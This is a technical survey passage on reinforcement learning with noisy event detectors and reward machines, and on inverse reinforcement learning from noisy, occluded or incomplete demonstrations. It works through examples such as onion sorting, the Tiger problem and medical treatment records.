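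Naive tracking fails because it always settles on one state, even when the evidence leaves two equally likely, and independent updating fails because it cannot undo an earlier update. The proof uses an abstract world with two hidden states, but a mine can also illustrate the problem with independent updating. Suppose the robot digs in a cell with a 0.5 chance of gold and later sees clear evidence that the rock was pyrite. The correct belief in u₁ falls to zero. Independent updating moves probability only along the machine's transitions, and none leads out of u₁ until the robot reaches the depot, so the belief stays at 0.5 or higher whatever the detector reports. A model that uses the whole history can revise its earlier estimate.

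Consistency is a property of the method with an ideal detector. A network trained on too little data can still be badly wrong.

### What the trained agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods in the gold mine and three larger simulated environments, with eight runs of each. For the larger environments, they trained the detectors on 2,000 correctly labelled episodes of random behaviour. In two of these, Traffic Light and Kitchen, they also kept training the detectors while the agents learned, which took more labelled data. The agents received true rewards only while training, so somebody had to know the true labels during that period.

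The Naive agent typically dug up pyrite at the 0.6 cell and went straight to the depot. The agent with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same places. The history-based agent dug in several different cells before leaving.

In Traffic Light, a car has to collect a package and drive home. It receives the penalty for running a red light only when it gets home. Its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses through the junction. The light tends to be red less than half the time, so the Naive method records "no violation" whenever the car reverses through. The Naive agent learned to do this, even on red, because it was faster. The other two methods retain some probability that the car ran a red light, and their agents learned to face the light and wait for green.

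In Kitchen, a cleaning robot earns its reward by leaving the house once three chores are done. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't check until it enters the kitchen. Independent updating treats every step spent outside as a fresh one-in-three chance, so the robot's belief that a given chore has been done by step t is 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps this is 98% for each chore and about 95% for all three, although the true chance that all three were done from the start is 1 in 27. The agent using independent updating often wandered around outside and never went in. The Naive agent did clean the kitchen, but its reasoning was no better. It assumed that every chore still needed doing because one in three is less than a half.

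All three methods worked in Colour Matching, where a robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. Only the history-based method tracked progress accurately on recordings of random driving. But the detectors were most uncertain near the distance at which a touch starts to count, so a trained agent could avoid the problem by driving closer.

Across the four environments, the history-based agents learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents that could see the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. The main drawback of the history-based model is that it works for only one reward machine, so each new task needs its own labelled histories. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn.

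### Learning the reward machine from noisy labels

These agents started with a correct reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced PROB-IRM, which also has to learn the machine, from detectors that make mistakes. Its test environment is an office grid with tasks such as "fetch coffee, then go to the office, and avoid the decorations".

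During an episode, the agent records a probability for every event at every step. PROB-IRM samples from these probabilities to produce several definite histories. ILASP, a logic-programming system, then searches for an automaton that accepts the successful histories, rejects the failed ones and neither accepts nor rejects unfinished ones. The search penalises each misclassified history and each extra condition in the automaton, so it generally does not add a condition to fit a history that appears only because of a rare sensor error. When the current automaton predicts the outcomes of episodes too poorly, PROB-IRM learns a new one. The method requires the agent to know for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure.

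The experiments set the noise by how far the agent can trust a detection, which can be much lower than the sensor's accuracy. A longer version of the work, by Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, gives an example with two coffee machines in 108 cells. If the sensor is right 99% of the time both when coffee is present and when it is absent, a detection is correct with probability

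(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

because the 106 cells without coffee produce many false alarms.

The 2024 experiments used trust levels of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. When only the sensors for the first step of a task were noisy, PROB-IRM usually matched agents with a handwritten reward machine. It did worse than them at 0.5 when the task was to collect both coffee and mail, and at 0.8 and 0.5 when the task was to visit four places in order. When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, the method was reliable down to about 0.75, but at 0.5 it did not finish within 24 hours.

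The 2026 version replaced the tables of action values with neural networks and added an environment with continuous movement. It solved nearly all the tasks at trust levels of 0.9 and 0.8, while a method that learned the automaton by treating every label as true got much worse with noise. Longer tasks remain difficult. At a trust level of 0.8, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and mostly failed at five, because the chance of recording a successful episode without errors falls exponentially with the episode's length.

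PROB-IRM tracks progress by independent updating, and small false probabilities accumulated here as well. When all the sensors were noisy in the coffee task, the 2026 agents performed better with the learned automaton than with the correct one. Under the correct automaton, the belief that the task was finished rose at every step and could end an episode early. The learned automaton slowed this rise. In another test, Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, and performance fell with both automata, perhaps partly because a classifier tends to repeat its mistake whenever it sees the same cell.

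### Vision-language models as detectors

A vision-language model answers questions about images, so it can serve as a detector without any training for the task. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the colour of the car's cell in images from Traffic Light. With Naive tracking and independent updating, its answers produced beliefs nearly as accurate as those from a detector trained on true labels. They tested this on 100 recorded episodes and did not train an agent with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o could not replace the history-based model, which depends on the particular reward machine.

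Newer systems use such models for more of the work. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025 that still depend on other sources of truth. ARM-FM has a model write the labelling function as a program, which requires the environment's source code. Ground-Compose-Reinforce learns the labelling function from hand-labelled examples and treats its output as correct. RM-VLM uses Gemma 4, an open-weights model, to write the reward machine from a task description and to label the images. The generated machine was correct in 114 of 120 runs. However, the agents in the main experiments used machines written by experts, so their results do not include errors from generating the machine.

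RM-VLM also updates the belief better, using each label's measured true-positive and false-positive rates and the combinations of labels that are possible in each state of the reward machine. Suppose the task is to reach a red object, every object has both a colour and a shape, and the detector reports "red" but no shape. A Naive agent would conclude that it had finished. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, RM-VLM would calculate a 94% probability that the agent had not finished, because a red object must also have a shape.

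Parac, Ardon and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated robot arm that has to manipulate a drawer, a window and a cube. The figures are average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | RM-VLM's update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
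| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RM-VLM also used a more detailed reward machine, with steps such as unlocking the drawer, so its update alone may not explain the whole gain. The results are still striking given how poor some of the labels were. Gemma 4 was 97% accurate at judging whether the window was unlocked, but only 59% accurate at judging whether it was fully open, where answering "no" every time would have scored 64%. RM-VLM presumably succeeded by giving the bad label little weight and relying on the good ones. It did worst on the task that required recognising a closed drawer and window, although a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 on that task with the same kind of labels.

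Independent updating can fail even when the errors are independent. Parac, Ardon and colleagues flipped 2% of the true labels at random in a grid task with six objects to visit in a set order. Success fell to 0.55 with Naive tracking, 0.79 with RM-VLM's update and zero with independent updating. They attribute the collapse to independent updating's flat prior, which gives every event a 50% chance of happening before the detector reports. With a 2% error rate, each "no" then leaves a 2% chance that the event happened. After 50 steps, the method calculates a 64% chance that an event the detector never reported has happened.

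RM-VLM's update fixes that problem but still assumes that errors at different moments are independent. In the robot-arm experiments, Gemma 4 labelled only every tenth frame and the researchers interpolated the labels in between, so neighbouring labels shared their errors. If a camera repeatedly misidentified the same piece of pyrite as gold, the update could still give the wrong result.

Such a mistake would also affect the behaviour the agent learns, because RM-VLM trains the agent without true rewards. It rewards the agent whenever the belief implies that the agent has earned more. A mining robot trained this way with independent updating would receive 0.97, minus the penalties for moving, for digging ten times in the 0.3 cell and going to the depot, even though it had collected only pyrite.

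*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a safer use for unreliable labels. The method trains a reward model on a vision-language model's labels, but uses it only to add a shaping term to the real reward. The term for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the reward model's estimate of how promising a state is and γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for an amount that depends only on the starting state, so bad labels can slow learning but don't change which policy is best. The method still needs the real reward, which in the mine has to come from somebody who can recognise gold.

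## A robot that learns to sort onions from a noisy camera

On a vegetable processing line, a worker picks onions off a conveyor belt, checks them for blemishes, drops the bad ones in a bin and puts the good ones back. *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (Suresh and Doshi, 2022) describes a robot arm that learned this job by watching a person do it. The person can see the onions clearly, but the robot watches through a depth camera and uses two neural networks to interpret the images. YOLO labels each onion as blemished or unblemished, and SA-Net identifies where the onion and the person's hand are. Both networks make mistakes, and a passer-by sometimes blocks the camera's view.

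The robot therefore has an unreliable record of competent behaviour. (A demonstrator who is also unsure of the state, or who knows something that the record leaves out, poses a different problem.)

### When the camera's errors look like choices

Suppose one onion in ten is blemished, the worker puts 98% of onions in the right place, and the camera misjudges 30% of them. Out of 1,000 onions, the camera labels 340 as blemished: 70 of the 100 blemished onions and 270 of the 900 good ones. The worker bins about 69 of those 70 and about 5 of those 270, so the recording shows the worker putting 78% of the onions labelled blemished back on the belt. A robot that treated the camera's labels as correct would infer that the worker prefers to leave blemished onions on the belt, and it would never use the bin.

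Watching for longer does not help, because the proportion settles at 78%. *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy* (Bogert, Gui and Doshi, 2022) reports the same pattern in a large set of randomly generated problems. When a learner replaced each reading with the most likely true value, its error stopped falling at a certain level, however many readings it received. A learner that used the correct observation model kept improving until it did as well as one with unlimited data.

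### A likelihood that allows for the camera

Ordinary IRL judges a candidate reward R by how probable it makes the demonstrator's choices. Write τ for a complete trajectory, meaning the true states s₁ to s_T and the true actions a₁ to a_T. Its probability is

P(τ | R) = P(s₁) × Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ; R) × Πₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π is the Boltzmann policy, the only factor that depends on R. Each new candidate for R requires solving the MDP again to find the Q-values that π uses.

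The robot never sees τ. It has only the readings o₁ to o_T and an observation model Z(o | s, a), where s and a are the demonstrator's state and action. The corrected likelihood adds up every trajectory that could have produced the readings:

P(o₁, …, o_T | R) = Σ_τ P(τ | R) × Πₜ Z(oₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

When the camera records a good onion going into the bin, either the worker binned a good onion or the camera missed a blemish. With the numbers above, the first explanation has a probability of 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.0126 and the second 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.0294, so the second is more than twice as likely. A reward that made the worker careless would make the first explanation more likely. Given enough onions and the camera's correct error rate, only a worker who bins 98% of blemished onions and 2% of good ones fits the recording.

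For a blocked frame, the robot also sums over every reading the camera might have produced. The probabilities of those readings add up to 1 for any given state and action, so that frame's Z drops out of the product, while π and T still connect the frames on either side. If the worker was inspecting an onion before the gap and has an empty hand after it, T leaves two possibilities, that the onion went into the bin or onto the belt, and π determines how likely each is.

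This shortcut requires the gaps to be unrelated to the state, which is a reasonable assumption when a passer-by causes them. It would fail in one of the experiments by Bogert and colleagues, where a radio tower tracks a fugitive whose signal is much more likely to go missing behind a mountain range. Their method therefore treats "no signal" as a reading. A learner that ignored these gaps soon stopped improving.

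For a demonstration of average length, the sum includes about 10³²¹ trajectories, because the onion task has 48 states and 5 actions, which make 240 combinations at each of 135 steps. Most of these trajectories contain impossible transitions. A program can add up the trajectories step by step, much as an agent updates its belief, or it can sample the likely ones. It also has to search for the reward that makes the total largest.

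### Listening to a patrol

Expectation maximisation alternates between estimating what the demonstrator probably did and inferring the reward, because each helps with the other. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, applied it to a robot that has to slip past another robot patrolling a hallway. The intruder hides in a side room, where it can seldom see the patroller but can hear it move.

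Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a single measurement gives a rough location. It takes a change in loudness to tell whether the patroller is approaching or leaving. Shahryari and Doshi therefore fitted a curve to the sound within each time step and used the curve as the reading. Their algorithm starts from a random reward and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the policy for the current reward, and use it with the microphone's observation model to find how probable each hidden trajectory is. From these probabilities, calculate how often the patroller is expected to have moved forward or turned round in each part of the hallway.
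2. Find the reward whose policy produces the same expected counts.

The first step requires a sum over trajectories. The program approximates it by Gibbs sampling, redrawing one hidden state or action at a time, given its neighbours and the sound.

In trials with real robots, the intruder had 30 minutes to learn the patrol and reach its goal unseen. It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs using expectation maximisation, 4 of 10 when it treated the most likely state and action at each moment as true, and 1 of 10 when it set off at a random time. Learning clearly did better than a random departure time, but the gap between 7 and 4 is weaker evidence, since two equally good methods would differ by that much in more than a third of such experiments. The same ranking is supported by the simulations, where the advantage of expectation maximisation grew with the noise.

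### Searching for the reward directly

Suresh and Doshi's method, MMAP-BIRL, skips the alternation. It describes the reward by a few weights,

R(s, a) = Σₖ θₖ φₖ(s, a)

where each feature φₖ is 1 if some fact holds and 0 otherwise. The onion task has six features. Four cover the possible placements (a good or bad onion, on the belt or in the bin), one covers turning to a new onion and one covers picking up an onion of unknown quality. The method multiplies the corrected likelihood by a prior over the weights, then climbs the gradient of the result. It sums over what is hidden ("marginal") and maximises over the weights ("maximum a posteriori"), hence MMAP. For a blocked stretch, it works forwards from the last reading before the gap and backwards from the first reading after it, and keeps only the readings that both searches can reach.

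Suresh and Doshi wanted an alternative to expectation maximisation because it tends to be slow and to settle on a local optimum. MMAP-BIRL uses gradient ascent, which can also stop at a local optimum, so the argument for using it depends on how well it performs.

Comparing the learned weights with the true ones is a poor measure of performance. In a toy problem with a fugitive on a 4 × 4 grid, the true weights were −0.5 and −1 for two places to avoid and 0.1 for the goal. With 30% noise and four blocked frames per trajectory, MMAP-BIRL learned −0.72, −0.84 and 0.69. The learned goal weight is about seven times too large, but all three signs are right, and the fugitive might well take the same route with either set of weights.

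Researchers therefore compare behaviour, using inverse learning error:

ILE = Σₛ |Vᴱ(s) − Vᴸ(s)|

Vᴱ(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the expert's policy, and Vᴸ(s) is the expected total under the learned policy. Both use the *true* reward. An error of zero means that the learned policy is as good as the expert's from every starting state, even if the learned reward looks quite different. The error depends on the number of states and the scale of the rewards, so it is hard to compare across tasks. It also requires a true reward. The designer of a toy problem knows that reward, but when the expert is a human worker, somebody has to write it down.

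On the grid, MMAP-BIRL had a lower inverse learning error than expectation maximisation, and its error grew more slowly as Suresh and Doshi hid more of the trajectories. A third method, which accounted for neither the noise nor the missing data, did worst.

### Fifty onions

For the onion task, Suresh and Doshi recorded 12 demonstrations, with an average of four blocked frames in each. They combined four locations for the onion, four for the hand and three judgements of quality (good, bad or unknown) to get the 48 states. They estimated the observation noise at about 30% by testing the two networks.

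MMAP-BIRL again had a lower inverse learning error than expectation maximisation and ran more than ten times as fast. The robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with each learned policy.

| | MMAP-BIRL | Expectation maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Blemished onions binned | 23 | 16 |
| Good onions binned | 2 | 10 |
| Good onions left on the belt | 18 | 15 |
| Blemished onions left on the belt | 7 | 9 |
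| Precision | 0.92 | 0.615 |
| Recall | 0.767 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, which was 23 out of 25 for MMAP-BIRL. Recall is the share of blemished onions that were binned, which was 23 out of 30.

Suresh and Doshi gave the expectation-maximisation baseline the same observation model, so the trial compares two ways of using the corrected likelihood and does not measure the benefit of modelling the noise. The evidence for that benefit is that the method that ignored the noise had a much higher inverse learning error on the onion demonstrations too.

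Fifty onions are enough to suggest a real difference in precision. If the two policies were equally precise, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. If they had equal recall, the gap in recall would occur by chance about 38% of the time, so that difference may well be luck. The two runs also used different mixes of onions, with 30 blemished in one and 25 in the other.

Each column describes one policy, learned from the same 12 demonstrations. Another set of demonstrations might have produced a different ranking, so sorting more onions with these policies would not show which algorithm is better. Testing the algorithms would require repeating the whole process, from recording to sorting, many times.

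The camera also causes some of the mistakes. The robot uses YOLO again while sorting, and its ordinary MDP policy treats YOLO's label as the onion's true condition. Even if the robot had learned the worker's preferences perfectly, it would still leave a blemished onion on the belt whenever YOLO labelled it good. The corrected likelihood accounts for camera noise during learning, but to sort well with the same camera, the robot would need a policy that tracks a belief about each onion's condition.

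### Learning the camera's error rates

All these methods need Z in advance. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) introduced RIMEO, which estimates Z from the demonstrations as they arrive.

This version of the onion task has 22 states and 5 actions, or 110 combinations, so a full table of how likely the camera is to mistake each combination for another would need about 12,000 probabilities. RIMEO instead describes each combination by eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the onion is blemished and whether it is going into the bin. It estimates how likely the camera is to get each feature right, then multiplies across the features to get the probability of a particular reading. If the camera is right about blemishes 70% of the time and about the bin 90% of the time, it will read "blemished, into the bin" as "good, into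 the bin" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, assuming that it gets the other features right.

The robot has no ground truth to check the camera's readings against, so it cannot count the camera's mistakes. RIMEO instead uses the confidence scores that YOLO and SA-Net attach to their outputs. It averages the scores for each reading, treats the average as the probability that the reading is correct, and looks for feature probabilities that reproduce these averages. If several sets fit, it picks the one with maximum entropy, which assumes the least beyond the data. It then passes the resulting Z to Shahryari and Doshi's method. When a new batch of demonstrations arrives, RIMEO updates its estimates using a short summary of the earlier ones.

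Arora and colleagues compared RIMEO with a simpler version that estimates Z by assuming every reading is true, and with two established IRL methods that have no observation model. After training on videos of a person sorting, RIMEO chose the same action as the expert in 96% of states. The simpler version levelled off at about 70%, and AIRL, the better known of the two IRL methods, never exceeded 48%. RIMEO took 97 seconds to converge, compared with 86 for the simpler version.

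The sorting test was a simulation with 24 onions, half of them blemished. RIMEO binned 8 blemished onions and 1 good one, for a precision of 89% and a recall of 67%. The simpler version binned 8 blemished and 3 good, and AIRL binned 5 blemished and 4 good. The expert's policy binned no good onions but only 7 blemished ones, because careful inspection is slow and it did not get to them all. RIMEO binned only two fewer good onions than the simpler version, so the 96% is better evidence that learning Z helped.

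RIMEO's weak point is its reliance on the confidence scores. A neural network can be 90% confident but right only 70% of the time, in which case RIMEO would set the error rate much too low. Arora and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse RIMEO's reward can explain the demonstrations than the true reward does, but the proof assumes the estimated Z approaches the true Z as data accumulate. Overconfident scores would break that assumption. In a test with simulated noise, RIMEO's estimates of the error rates were closer to the true values than the simpler version's, but never matched them. Arora and colleagues suggest one cause may be the assumption that the features are independent.

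*A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2022) addresses another source of error by allowing for the possibility that a reading came from something other than the demonstrator. In a simulated sorting task, only a learner with perfect knowledge of what the demonstrator did performed better than this method.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

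The example of the worker from the start of this section shows how much can depend on Z. Suppose the robot assumes a misreading rate and uses the recording to estimate both how many onions are blemished and what the worker does with them.

| Assumed misreading rate | Inferred share of onions blemished | Inferred share of blemished onions binned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34% | 22% |
| 20% | 23% | 36% |
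| 25% | 18% | 50% |
| 29% | 12% | 81% |
| 30% (true) | 10% | 98% |

An error of one percentage point makes a careful worker look careless. At 25% the worker seems to have no preference, and below 25% the preference seems reversed. Above about 30%, no worker's behaviour would match the recording exactly, and the closest match is a worker who never misses a blemish.

This is a hard case because blemishes are rare. If half the onions were blemished, even a robot that trusted the camera completely would see the worker bin 69% of those that looked bad. It would correctly infer that the worker prefers to bin blemished onions, but it would misjudge how strongly, which matters when it has to decide how much time an inspection is worth.

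The mistake is hard to catch because every row of the table fits the recording perfectly. A careful worker seen through a poor camera produces the same proportions as a careless worker seen through a good one. *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control* (2025) describes a related problem in recovering the costs behind a movement. Its method reproduced the true movement well even from very noisy recordings. But when two costs are correlated, such as those on a joint's velocity and on its jerk, changing their weights hardly alters the best movement, so a good fit is weak evidence that the weights are right.

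Recent theory is most reassuring when the noise is known. Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, recover a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) from noisy recordings of states and actions. Their method works with averages of powers of the readings. If a reading y is the true value x plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², then

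E[y²] = E[x²] + σ²

so subtracting σ² gives the average that a perfect sensor would have produced. Similar corrections work for higher powers. Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to a cost that explains the expert's behaviour, as the number of demonstrations and the precision of the numerical approximation increase. In a simulated heating system, 512 demonstrations brought the average error down to about 0.02, on weights scaled to length 1, at all three noise levels they tried.

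The proof requires a known noise distribution, which Wang and colleagues expect designers to obtain by calibrating the sensor. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 and the designer enters 0.05, the method subtracts a variance of 0.0025 instead of 0.01, and more demonstrations will not correct the error. The method also requires the noise to be independent of the true state and action, which may not hold for a camera that misses blemishes in poor light. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) likewise assumes that measurement errors are independent across time steps.

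Results are mixed for the other half of the likelihood, the model of how the demonstrator chooses. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, within limits, assuming the wrong β only rescales the reward. But if the expert is mistaken about the objective, more demonstrations do not remove the resulting bias. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. None of these results is about cameras, but the onion table suggests that errors in Z can be just as damaging.

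The remedy is to get information about the camera from outside the demonstrations. Given that exactly 10% of the onions were blemished, the robot could calculate the 30% error rate from the 34% that looked blemished, provided the camera misjudges good and bad onions equally often. Otherwise, somebody can check a sample of frames by hand. Estimating a 30% error rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,100 frames if the errors are independent. If the camera makes the same mistake in every frame that shows a particular onion, the sample must include about 2,100 different onions.

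## Inferring rewards when the parties see different things

The worker in the onion experiment could see every blemish, but the robot had a poor view of what the worker did. Other problems arise when the parties have different information about the task itself. The demonstrator may be unsure of the state, or the learner may later have to do the job with worse sensors than the demonstrator had. The data may omit something the demonstrator knew. When people judge an agent's behaviour instead of demonstrating the task, they may see only part of what it did.

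### The demonstrator is unsure

An expert who follows the optimal Tiger rule listens about 2.7 times per round, then opens the treasure's door in 97% of rounds. A learner who models this expert with an MDP, as if the expert could see the tiger, will underestimate the penalty for meeting it and misread the listening. To this learner, the expert appears to gain nothing by listening, yet does it almost three times as often as opening the treasure's door, so the learner can only conclude that the expert likes listening.

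The Boltzmann model puts a number on this mistake. The two doors are symmetrical, so the future is worth the same whatever the expert does now, and any difference between the Q-values of two actions comes from their immediate rewards. Matching the observed frequencies gives

R(listen) − R(treasure) = ln(2.7 / 0.97) / β ≈ 1.02 / β

With β at 0.1 and the treasure's reward fixed at 10, the learner infers a reward of about +20 for each listen, when the true reward is −1. An agent that optimised this inferred reward would listen forever instead of opening a door.

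In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Choi and Kim (2011) model the expert's situation as a POMDP. They look for a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal given what the expert could observe. One of their motivating examples is a spoken dialogue system, which has to weigh the burden of asking another question against the risk of misunderstanding the user. Designers usually set the penalties for each by trial and error.

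In the simpler version of the problem, the learner has the expert's policy as a finite-state controller. A reward explains the policy if no change to the controller would increase its value at any belief the expert reaches. The value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of rewards, so each comparison with an altered controller gives a linear inequality, and a linear program can find a reward that satisfies them all.

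However, a POMDP has infinitely many policies to compare. Choi and Kim consider only small changes to the expert's controller, and their most efficient scheme mostly changes one memory state's response to one observation at a time. In a navigation problem called Heaven/Hell, this scheme required 3,260 altered memory states. Trying every combination of an action and a full set of responses would have required more than 10¹⁴.

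As usual in IRL, many rewards fit the expert's behaviour. Choi and Kim prefer rewards that have few non-zero entries and make the alternatives to the expert's policy look as bad as possible. In Tiger, this gave −1 for listening, 5.68 for the treasure and −100 for the tiger, after a transformation that doesn't affect which policy is best. The treasure's value is too low, but the optimal policy under these rewards is exactly the expert's.

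The preference for simple rewards does not always work. In a problem where a rover samples rocks of unknown quality, the expert's policy was optimal for the learned reward, but so was another policy, and the solver chose that one. Under the true reward, the expert's policy was worth 21.1, and the solver's was worth 13.4 less.

A subtler problem appears in Heaven/Hell, where the agent has to reach heaven and avoid hell but doesn't know which of two places is which until it visits a priest. The expert goes to the priest and then to heaven. Choi and Kim's learned reward gave +1 for moves along this route, which made the walk to the priest valuable in itself. This reproduces the expert's behaviour in this maze, but if a sign at the start identified heaven, an agent with this reward would still have a reason to visit the priest.

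One way to prevent this is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Choi and Kim also developed algorithms that learn from recorded actions and observations, using features that the designer chooses. The algorithms reconstruct the expert's beliefs by Bayes' rule, then alternate between proposing a reward and solving the POMDP for it. When the features distinguished only heaven, hell and everywhere else, the reward could not single out visits to the priest. Two of the three algorithms still matched the expert's performance, and the third came close.

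These algorithms need T, Z and a record of what the expert observed. They also assume that the expert's own model is correct. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) drops this assumption and treats people as acting optimally for their own model of the task, which may be wrong. In Tiger, for example, a player who believed their hearing was 65% accurate, when it was actually 85%, would wait for a lead of five. A learner who assumed that the player knew the true figure would infer an enormous fear of the tiger.

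### The learner has poorer sensors

Now suppose the expert can see the tiger but the learner will only be able to hear it. The expert opens the treasure's door immediately in every round. These demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening, because an expert who can see the tiger would not listen even if there were no penalty. They also don't show whether the penalty for meeting the tiger is 20 points or 2,000. The learner needs to know both penalties to decide how sure to be before opening a door. A similar gap arises when engineers train a policy in simulation with perfect state information and then run it on a robot's sensors.

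*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses a specification to fill this gap. In Tiger, the designer might require at least a 0.9 probability that the agent finds the treasure without meeting the tiger. Opening a door after one listen would not meet that requirement, but waiting for a lead of two would. The specification gives the learner a reason to keep listening, even though the expert never listened.

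The method describes the reward as a weighted sum of features, as in the onion task. It looks for a policy that accumulates the same average amount of each feature as the expert and satisfies an LTL formula with at least a chosen probability. Many policies may qualify, so it picks the one with the highest causal entropy:

H = Σₜ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is the discount factor. Maximising H favours the most random policy that meets the other requirements, so the learner does not commit to choices that the demonstrations and specification don't support.

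In an MDP, this is a convex problem if the unknowns are visit counts: μ(s), the discounted number of visits to state s, and ν(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a there. A convex problem has no inferior local optima in which an algorithm can get stuck. But when the learner sees only an observation o, its policy σ(a | o) must treat states that look identical in the same way. This adds the constraint

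ν(s, a) = μ(s) × Σₒ Z(o | s) σ(a | o)

which multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, and makes the problem nonconvex. Averaging two valid solutions can now give an invalid one. Suppose a robot cannot tell two corridors apart. One policy always turns left and spends most of its time in the first corridor, while another always turns right and spends most of its time in the second. The average of their visit counts describes a robot that usually turns left in the first corridor and right in the second, which this robot cannot do.

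Djeumou and colleagues handle the constraint by solving a series of convex approximations:

1. Start with a policy and its exact visit counts, and replace the product of unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate nearby.
2. Solve the resulting linear program. Limit how much each action's probability can change, because the approximation gets worse further away.
3. Calculate the exact visit counts for the new policy. If it improves the true objective, keep it and allow larger changes next time. Otherwise, return to the old policy and allow only smaller changes.

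An outer loop adjusts the reward, lowering a feature's weight if the policy accumulates more of that feature than the expert did. The result may be only locally optimal. The program also penalises falling short of the required probability but still allows it, so a designer should check the final policy's actual probability of satisfying the formula.

The main experiment used a small maze in which the agent could see only the walls around it, so six corridor cells looked identical. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping. The specification required the agent to avoid two bad cells with a probability of at least 0.9. Without the specification, a learner with no memory earned 57% less reward from an expert who could see the agent's exact location than from one with limited sight. Giving the learner ten memory states reduced the loss to 18%. With the specification, the expert's extra information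 barely affected the learner's performance.

The specification worked because the designer already knew that the bad cells mattered. It would have helped less if the designer had left out one of the dangers. The method also still needs a good model, because it assumes that T and Z are known.

The series of approximations is most useful for large problems. In the maze, SARSOP, an established POMDP solver, earned 47.8 with the true reward, and Djeumou and colleagues' solver with ten memory states earned 46.3. In a pursuit game with 36,361 states, SARSOP produced no policy within an hour, but the new solver did. Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, also tested the approach in a high-fidelity simulator built with the Unity game engine.

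### The record leaves something out

Medical records rarely contain everything a doctor knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves it out. The patients therefore look identical to a learner, although three-quarters receive B and the rest receive A.

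Under the Boltzmann model, the ratio of the two choices is exp(β(Q(B) − Q(A))). Setting this equal to 3 gives

Q(B) − Q(A) = ln 3 / β ≈ 1.1 / β

The learner therefore infers that B is moderately better for everyone and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time. A policy that maximises the inferred reward gives B to every patient, which is wrong for 25% of them. A policy that picks treatments at random in the same proportions as the doctors treats 37.5% of patients wrongly, because it chooses correctly with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625.

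Driving data can have the same problem. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the data omits how hard the car in front is braking, which affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars. Ordinary IRL may then fail to produce a policy as good as the driver's. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) distinguishes information like this, which the expert can use, from noise that affects both states and actions but that the expert does not observe.

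The treatment data cannot show whether the doctors made mistakes or used information that the dataset omits. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are nearly optimal and ask how little missing information would explain their choices. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, has two phases. The first applies ordinary IRL to the recorded data and produces a shared reward r̄(x, a), where x is the recorded part of the state. The second freezes this reward and adds a separate correction for each patient:

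r(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, cₖ) zₖ(a)

Each cₖ is a point in the space of recorded states, and κ is close to 1 near that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The numbers zₖ(a) raise or lower the reward for action a around that point. The algorithm searches for corrections that make the patient's recorded treatments look nearly optimal, and penalises their total size. In the blood-pressure example, patients who received B would need little or no correction, while those who received A would need one large enough to overcome B's advantage.

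Freezing the shared reward prevents the algorithm from fitting the choices by changing the reward for everyone. The form of the corrections must also be fixed, because if the algorithm could multiply them by any factor, it could make the z values arbitrarily small, and their size would be meaningless.

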